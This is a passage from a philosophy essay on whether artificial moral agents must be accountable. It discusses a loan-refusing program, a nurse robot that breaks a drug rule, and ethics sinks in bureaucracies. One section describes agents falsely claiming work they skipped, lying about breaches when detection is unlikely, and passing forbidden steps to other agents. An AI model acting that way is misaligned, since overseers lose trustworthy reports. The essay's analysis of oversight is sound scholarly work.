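Himma considers the first two steps comparatively uncontroversial. But in step 2, "accountable" seems to mean that we should judge the agent's behaviour by moral standards, while in step 3 it seems to mean that the agent is a suitable target for praise and censure. We can judge a lending program's decisions unfair without thinking the program could be ashamed of them. Himma could use the second, stronger meaning in both steps, and he does treat "accountable" and "morally responsible" as equivalent. But step 2 would then be controversial, because he would have to assume that only suitable targets for censure can have duties.

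Himma has a second argument that moral agency requires consciousness. A moral agent must choose freely and know right from wrong. To do this, it must have concepts like "wrong", grasp basic moral principles, notice which facts make a principle relevant, and apply the principle correctly in clear cases, such as setting fire to a person. He thinks it reasonable to believe that all of this presupposes consciousness.

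Semler (2025) disagrees. According to *Paper*, MINT Lab's summary of her article, she argues that something could act, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality without being conscious. We could test most of the abilities on Himma's list from the outside, and current language models usually do well in clear cases. Understanding is harder to test, and I don't think either side can settle the matter by pointing to a machine's behavior.

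It is also unclear what would change if Himma were right. If someone proved that the lending program is not conscious, the applicant would still want to know why it refused her. Engineers would still have to decide what the program should record, and the bank who should answer her letter.

### Asking about practices instead

Behdadi and Munthe (2020) review the debate about artificial moral agents in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* and doubt that the two sides are discussing the same concept. On the "standard" view, a moral agent needs rationality, free will and consciousness, while on the "functionalist" view, the right behaviour and reactions are enough.

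Some of the disagreement concerns responsibility. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson hold that a machine can do the right thing and justify it without being responsible for it. Others hold that a machine can be responsible without being a moral agent, because holding it responsible serves some social purpose. Behdadi and Munthe object that the Andersons' position rules out by definition the view that moral agents who do wrong deserve blame. A similar objection applies to Himma, whose definition rules out the Andersons' position.

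Behdadi and Munthe propose that we ask how far artificial entities should take part in practices that normally involve moral agents, instead of asking what makes something a moral agent. For the bank, this means asking whether the program should hear complaints about its own decisions, whether it should be able to reverse a refusal, and whether the bank may present the program's explanation as its own. The answers can differ, and they depend on such things as how valuable the program's work is and whom it could harm. They can also change over time. Behdadi and Munthe compare very advanced machines to children, whom we gradually hold responsible for more as they grow up.

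Himma could reply that his question has only been postponed. To decide whether to include the program in the practice of blaming, we have to know whether it is a suitable target for blame, which may well depend partly on whether it is conscious. This seems right, but it only affects practices that depend on the agent's feelings. We can decide whether the program should keep records without knowing whether it is conscious.

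Behdadi and Munthe themselves raise another difficulty, which they call the demarcation problem. Any criterion that excludes machines from a practice may also exclude some people who belong in it, and one that includes all those people may let in some machines. For example, requiring everyone to explain their own reasons accurately would exclude many people who sincerely misremember why they did something.

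The problem is less serious for particular practices than for moral agency in general. A bank expects its loan officers to keep better records of their reasons than it expects of its customers, and nobody concludes that the customers are not moral agents. The bank can likewise set a high standard for a lending program.

### Why let an agent break a rule?

The claims about design and deployment need a different kind of support. In *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large*, Chopra and Singh (2018) argue that researchers have focused too much on the decisions of individual agents. They want to judge whole sociotechnical systems, which consist of people, organisations, and the software and equipment they use.

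Chopra and Singh illustrate this with Jean Valjean, the hero of Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*, who steals a loaf of bread to feed his sister's family. Stealing is wrong, and so is letting them starve. Chopra and Singh fault the society that left him with only these options, and don't pass judgment on Valjean himself.

On their definition, a system is ethical at a given time, relative to certain values, if and only if its outcomes at that time align with those values. Whether a system is ethical can therefore change over time and depends on which values are used to judge it. The definition doesn't mention accountability, so a lending system could meet it by luck, even if no one could question its decision to refuse a loan. Accountability matters on this view because it helps people find out when outcomes no longer align with values and respond.

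It also matters because Chopra and Singh want agents to be autonomous, which for them includes being able to break norms. Their reasoning is roughly as follows:

1. Norms do not fit every situation, and people discover better ones partly by departing from the old ones.
2. So agents should be able to break norms.
3. An agent that can break norms can also do so for bad reasons.
4. If others can call on it to explain itself, they can distinguish good reasons from bad ones and respond accordingly.
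5. So an agent's autonomy is acceptable if it is also accountable.

Chopra and Singh go further and say that an agent is autonomous if and only if it is accountable. But a dictator can be autonomous without being accountable, since he can break any rule and answer to nobody. It is more plausible that autonomous agents *should* be accountable, and this weaker claim is enough for their argument.

*New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems* (Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda that Singh co-wrote, also holds that agents may violate any norm, though norms provide the basis for accountability. In one example, an agent decides how loudly to ring its user's phone. If it puts safety above privacy, it will ring loudly during meetings when a relative calls, and other people's agents will sanction it. Murukannaiah and colleagues want agents to learn from such sanctions.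 But, as with the doctor who missed an appointment, the other agents might judge it differently if it could tell them that the call was about an accident.

### The nurse and the prohibited drug

Chopra and Singh's best example is a nurse who breaks a rule to save a life. The nurse, Don, must not give his patient Charlie a certain controlled drug without a prescription from Alice, a physician, but Charlie is flat-lining. Suppose that Alice cannot be reached, that the drug would save Charlie, and that a robot is in Don's place. The robot's designers could have taken any of three approaches.

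| Design | During the emergency | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The software blocks the drug without a prescription | Charlie dies | Nobody has broken the rule |
| The robot does whatever it calculates to be right | The robot gives the drug if its calculation is correct | The hospital finds that a drug is missing |
| The robot can break the rule but must account for it | The robot gives the drug if its judgment is correct | The hospital hears its reasons, checks them and may change the rule |

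Machine ethicists have mostly worked on the second kind of design. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan explain that engineers can program a moral theory into the machine, train it on many examples of moral judgments, or combine the two. A simple self-driving car programmed with a moral theory would count the pedestrians in each lane and, if it could not avoid a crash, swerve towards the smaller group. When a patient refuses medication, the Andersons' EthEl, which combines principles with learning from experts, weighs the possible harm against the patient's right to decide.

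A robot of this kind could treat Charlie just as well as an accountable one could, since accountability doesn't help the robot decide in the few seconds available. There would be much less reason to ask for explanations if its designers could guarantee that it always decided correctly, but they can't. The hospital cannot tell from the missing drug alone whether the robot made a justified exception or malfunctioned. It needs to know what the robot observed and why it acted. If the hospital learns that Alice was unreachable for twenty minutes, it can also make sure that another physician is available next time, which improving the robot's decisions would not do.

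Chopra and Singh argue that designers cannot replace accountability, which requires an agent to explain itself, with a penalty for breaking the rule. If Don loses his bonus whenever he breaks the rule, his new rule is effectively to obey or lose the bonus, and once he has lost it he owes no explanation. The problem is more obvious for a machine. If engineers train the robot with a penalty of 50 points for giving the drug without a prescription, it will learn to give the drug whenever it expects to gain more than 50 points by doing so. Conversely, even if Don knows that nobody will punish him for saving Charlie, he still has to account for the drug.

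None of this shows that the robot itself must give the account. In another of Chopra and Singh's cases, adapted from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a lender's algorithm rejects creditworthy black applicants even though it doesn't use race as a criterion. A regulator calls the lender to account. In one version, the regulator finds that the lender broke no rule, was not negligent and could not have known, so it does not blame the lender. The regulator then proposes a stricter rule against discrimination and has the lender monitor its outcomes and report them every quarter. The lender must now change its algorithm or risk breaking the new rule.

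The algorithm produces no explanation in this case, yet the process works reasonably well for future applicants, though those already rejected would need a separate remedy. Chopra and Singh's argument therefore strongly supports the claim about deployment. It supports the claim about design only where people cannot reconstruct the reasons without the machine's help, as may happen when a robot was alone with a patient.

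### Could an accountable machine shield the people behind it?

Véliz feared that people would escape blame if we blamed their algorithms. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, call the result an "ethics sink", a responsibility gap that people fail to notice because they mistakenly treat something as a moral agent. A public office has an ethics sink if its staff tell a rejected claimant that the system made the decision and everyone accepts this answer.

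Schmitz and Bryson identify two likely causes, which are human-like interfaces that make people attribute moral qualities to a product and the habit of treating technical measures as punishments. Floridi and Sanders suggested that people could "censure" a misbehaving artificial agent by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it. Schmitz and Bryson compare this to swatting a fly and see little value in calling either an attribution of responsibility. They argue that a participant in a system of rewards and punishments must reliably care about them. Engineers can make a program respond to incentives, but they can just as easily remove that response or replace the memories it depends on.

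They do not conclude that public offices should avoid AI. On their view, ethics sinks result from decisions about how to design the technology and the institution, so better decisions can prevent them. They propose three rules:

- keep clear and just lines of human accountability for every decision that AI affects;
- make sure that people can verify whether the system is working correctly;
- introduce AI only where it does not stop the bureaucracy from carrying out the law faithfully or providing long-term stability.

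An official can satisfy the second rule without knowing how the program works. If it highlights the points on which two documents disagree, for example, she can check the result by reading them. But checking takes time, and a manager can nominally satisfy the first rule by making an official responsible for decisions she cannot properly check. Schmitz and Bryson borrow Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position, who takes the blame for a system she could not control. A loan officer with thirty seconds to approve each of the program's refusals would be in this position. Schmitz and Bryson therefore require that whoever answers for a decision also have some discretion over it.

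The third rule comes from an argument about diversity. Officials have different consciences, and some question bad instructions or report wrongdoing. Schmitz and Bryson think this diversity helps keep a state stable, and that replacing many officials with one system could remove it. Using the system could therefore make an office worse even if its line of accountability is clear.

Formosa and Ryan accept that people tend to blame robots even when the robots are clearly not responsible, but they reply that we don't have to make this mistake. If a machine is not responsible at all, we should hold its developer, owner or user to account. If it is partly responsible, the law can assign the rest of the responsibility. For example, everyone who uses a self-driving car could pay a compulsory tax or insurance premium to cover the harm such cars cause. They also compare owners of machines to dog owners,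 who can be responsible for what their dogs do without fully controlling them.

This shows that people can assign responsibility sensibly, but Schmitz and Bryson worry about organisations that benefit when people don't. A bank that wants fewer complaints has no reason to correct an applicant who thinks the program is to blame. We need a rule that the bank still has a duty to answer, whatever the program has already explained.

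With such a rule, a program that explains its decisions could make it *harder* for the bank to avoid responsibility. If the program's records show that it used postcodes because a manager added them to its data in March, the applicant knows to ask about that manager. The objection is therefore a poor reason not to build machines that can explain what they did. Behdadi and Munthe suggest erring on the side of treating a machine as a moral agent when in doubt. That would be risky unless this rule were already in place.

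### Good accounts without good conduct

If engineers reward an agent for its explanations, it may learn to explain itself well without behaving any better. The Andersons' standard for machines, which Behdadi and Munthe quote, has this weakness. It requires a machine to do what we would consider right and be able to justify its action by citing an acceptable principle that it is following. But an examiner who sees only the action and the citation can't tell whether the machine followed the principle or found a suitable one afterwards.

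Engineers can more easily check whether an agent's account of its decision is true if the agent has explicit principles, as EthEl does, because they can see which principle produced the decision. A language model has no explicit list of principles to inspect. Current agents already claim to have done work that they skipped, so training them to give more convincing accounts could easily make false ones harder to detect.

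Penalties can add to the problem. Suppose a marketplace takes 10 points from an agent's rating when the agent admits a breach, 30 when a check exposes a false account, and none when a lie goes undetected. If the chance of detection is below one third, an agent loses fewer points on average by lying than by admitting the breach. The marketplace could check more often, penalise false accounts more heavily or be more lenient towards agents that report their own breaches.

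It could also reward an account only for matching records the agent didn't write. Even then, an agent might keep a forbidden step out of its own record by passing it to another agent. Chopra and Singh point out that if Alice avoids a tracking system by getting Bob to act for her, she is still accountable for the norms she violates.

Artificial agents may learn to write explanations that satisfy an auditor, as human officials do, even when the explanations are false. We don't usually conclude that officials should therefore stop giving reasons, but requiring explanations is of little use by itself. If engineers cannot make an agent's explanations checkable, it may be better for the agent to give none, because a convincing false explanation can end an inquiry that would otherwise have continued.

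### Isn't it enough for machines to be safe?

van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, doubt that anyone needs artificial moral agents in the first place. By these they mean robots that reason about moral matters, beyond safety and security, without a human's input at the time. They argue that the usual reasons for building them fail, and that companies should stop developing them for sale until machine ethicists have better ones.

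One reason given for building moral machines is that they would do less harm. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that we already know how to deal with harmful machines. We put sensors in lift doors and guards on lawnmowers, and we keep chainsaws away from young children. They argue that preventing harm is a matter of safety, and that calling a robot "moral" misleads people into thinking it might care about them.

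They also distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home needs training, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Similarly, a system called Corti listens to emergency calls and uses the caller's speech and breathing to estimate whether someone is at risk of a heart attack. Lives depend on it, but the human operator makes the decisions and is responsible for them.

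Their argument is about moral reasoning, but it extends to accountability. A passenger would rather have a lift that never crushes anyone than one that can explain why it crushed someone. If spending money on sensors would prevent more harm than spending it on explanations, the money should go to sensors.

Formosa and Ryan agree that a toaster only needs to be safe. But they describe three kinds of situation in which safety is not enough:

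- a machine could allow harm by doing nothing, as when someone falls into a river beside a robot that is merely designed not to push people in;
- a machine has to weigh one person's safety against another's, as when a robot nurse has too little medicine for all the patients who need it;
- safety conflicts with another value, as when a patient who understands the risks refuses a drug.

People should sometimes make moral decisions instead of machines. But Formosa and Ryan think a machine may need to make them when handing them to a human would be impossible, too slow, too inefficient or otherwise inappropriate. A self-driving car, for example, cannot consult anyone during an emergency stop.

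Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also suggest restricting where complex machines operate. Nobody can predict the next move of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, but its moves can't hurt anyone. Robbins later developed this into the idea of "envelopment". A dishwasher works inside a box, so it can't injure passers-by, and self-driving cars could likewise have zones without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan object that people everywhere else would be left with human drivers, who are more dangerous than self-driving cars. A car could also break down inside the zone, or an animal could get in, and the other cars might still have to choose whom to protect.

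Part of this dispute is about what "artificial moral agent" means. Byford, Fossa and colleagues (2019), who replied to van Wynsberghe and Robbins in defence of machine ethics, also use the term for machines designed to avoid unethical consequences, so a well-designed lift might qualify. Formosa and Ryan use it more narrowly, for machines that represent ethical considerations explicitly, and they still think we need some of these.

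I find their examples convincing, but they show only that some machines have to make moral choices. The car that counts pedestrians makes one without being able to explain it to anybody. To get from moral choices to accountability, we need to consider the people who lose out. Suppose the robot nurse gives the last dose to one of two patients. It might have judged that the other patient was less likely to recover, or it might have relied on an out-of-date record. Her family can legitimately ask why she went without. Excellent hospital safety statistics wouldn't answer that question, and making the robot perfectly reliable wouldn't either.

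The relative importance of safety and accountability depends on the machine. Almost everyone agrees on what counts as a failure in a lift, and the manufacturer can answer for it. The more a machine has to choose between people or between values, the less we can tell from its safety record whether it treated someone properly.

### Which claims survive?

The meaning of "moral agent" does not justify making accountability a requirement. People can define the term so that it implies accountability, but the definition doesn't determine what anyone should build or permit.

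The claim about design holds in a limited form. Designers should build in the ability to give an account when a machine may break rules or has to choose between people, and nobody could otherwise find out why it acted as it did. Others must be able to check the account, and the machine must change its behaviour, or let people change it, when they judge that it was wrong. The machine does not need to feel shame. Corti doesn't need the ability to give an account, because a human operator makes the decision, and a lift doesn't need it either.

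The claim about deployment is the best supported of the three, and it applies to any machine whose decisions could wrong someone. One bank might have a program that discusses every loan refusal at length, but no employee who can overturn one. Another might have a program that gives no reasons, but staff who can rerun an application with a different postcode, approve the loan and compensate the applicant for the delay. An applicant would be better off at the second bank.

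She would be even better off if the second bank's program also kept an accurate record of its reasons, because the staff would spend less time searching for the mistake. But if someone released a lending program that ran on its own, with no company responsible for it, even truthful and detailed explanations would not make it acceptable, because there would be nobody to pay her or correct the program.
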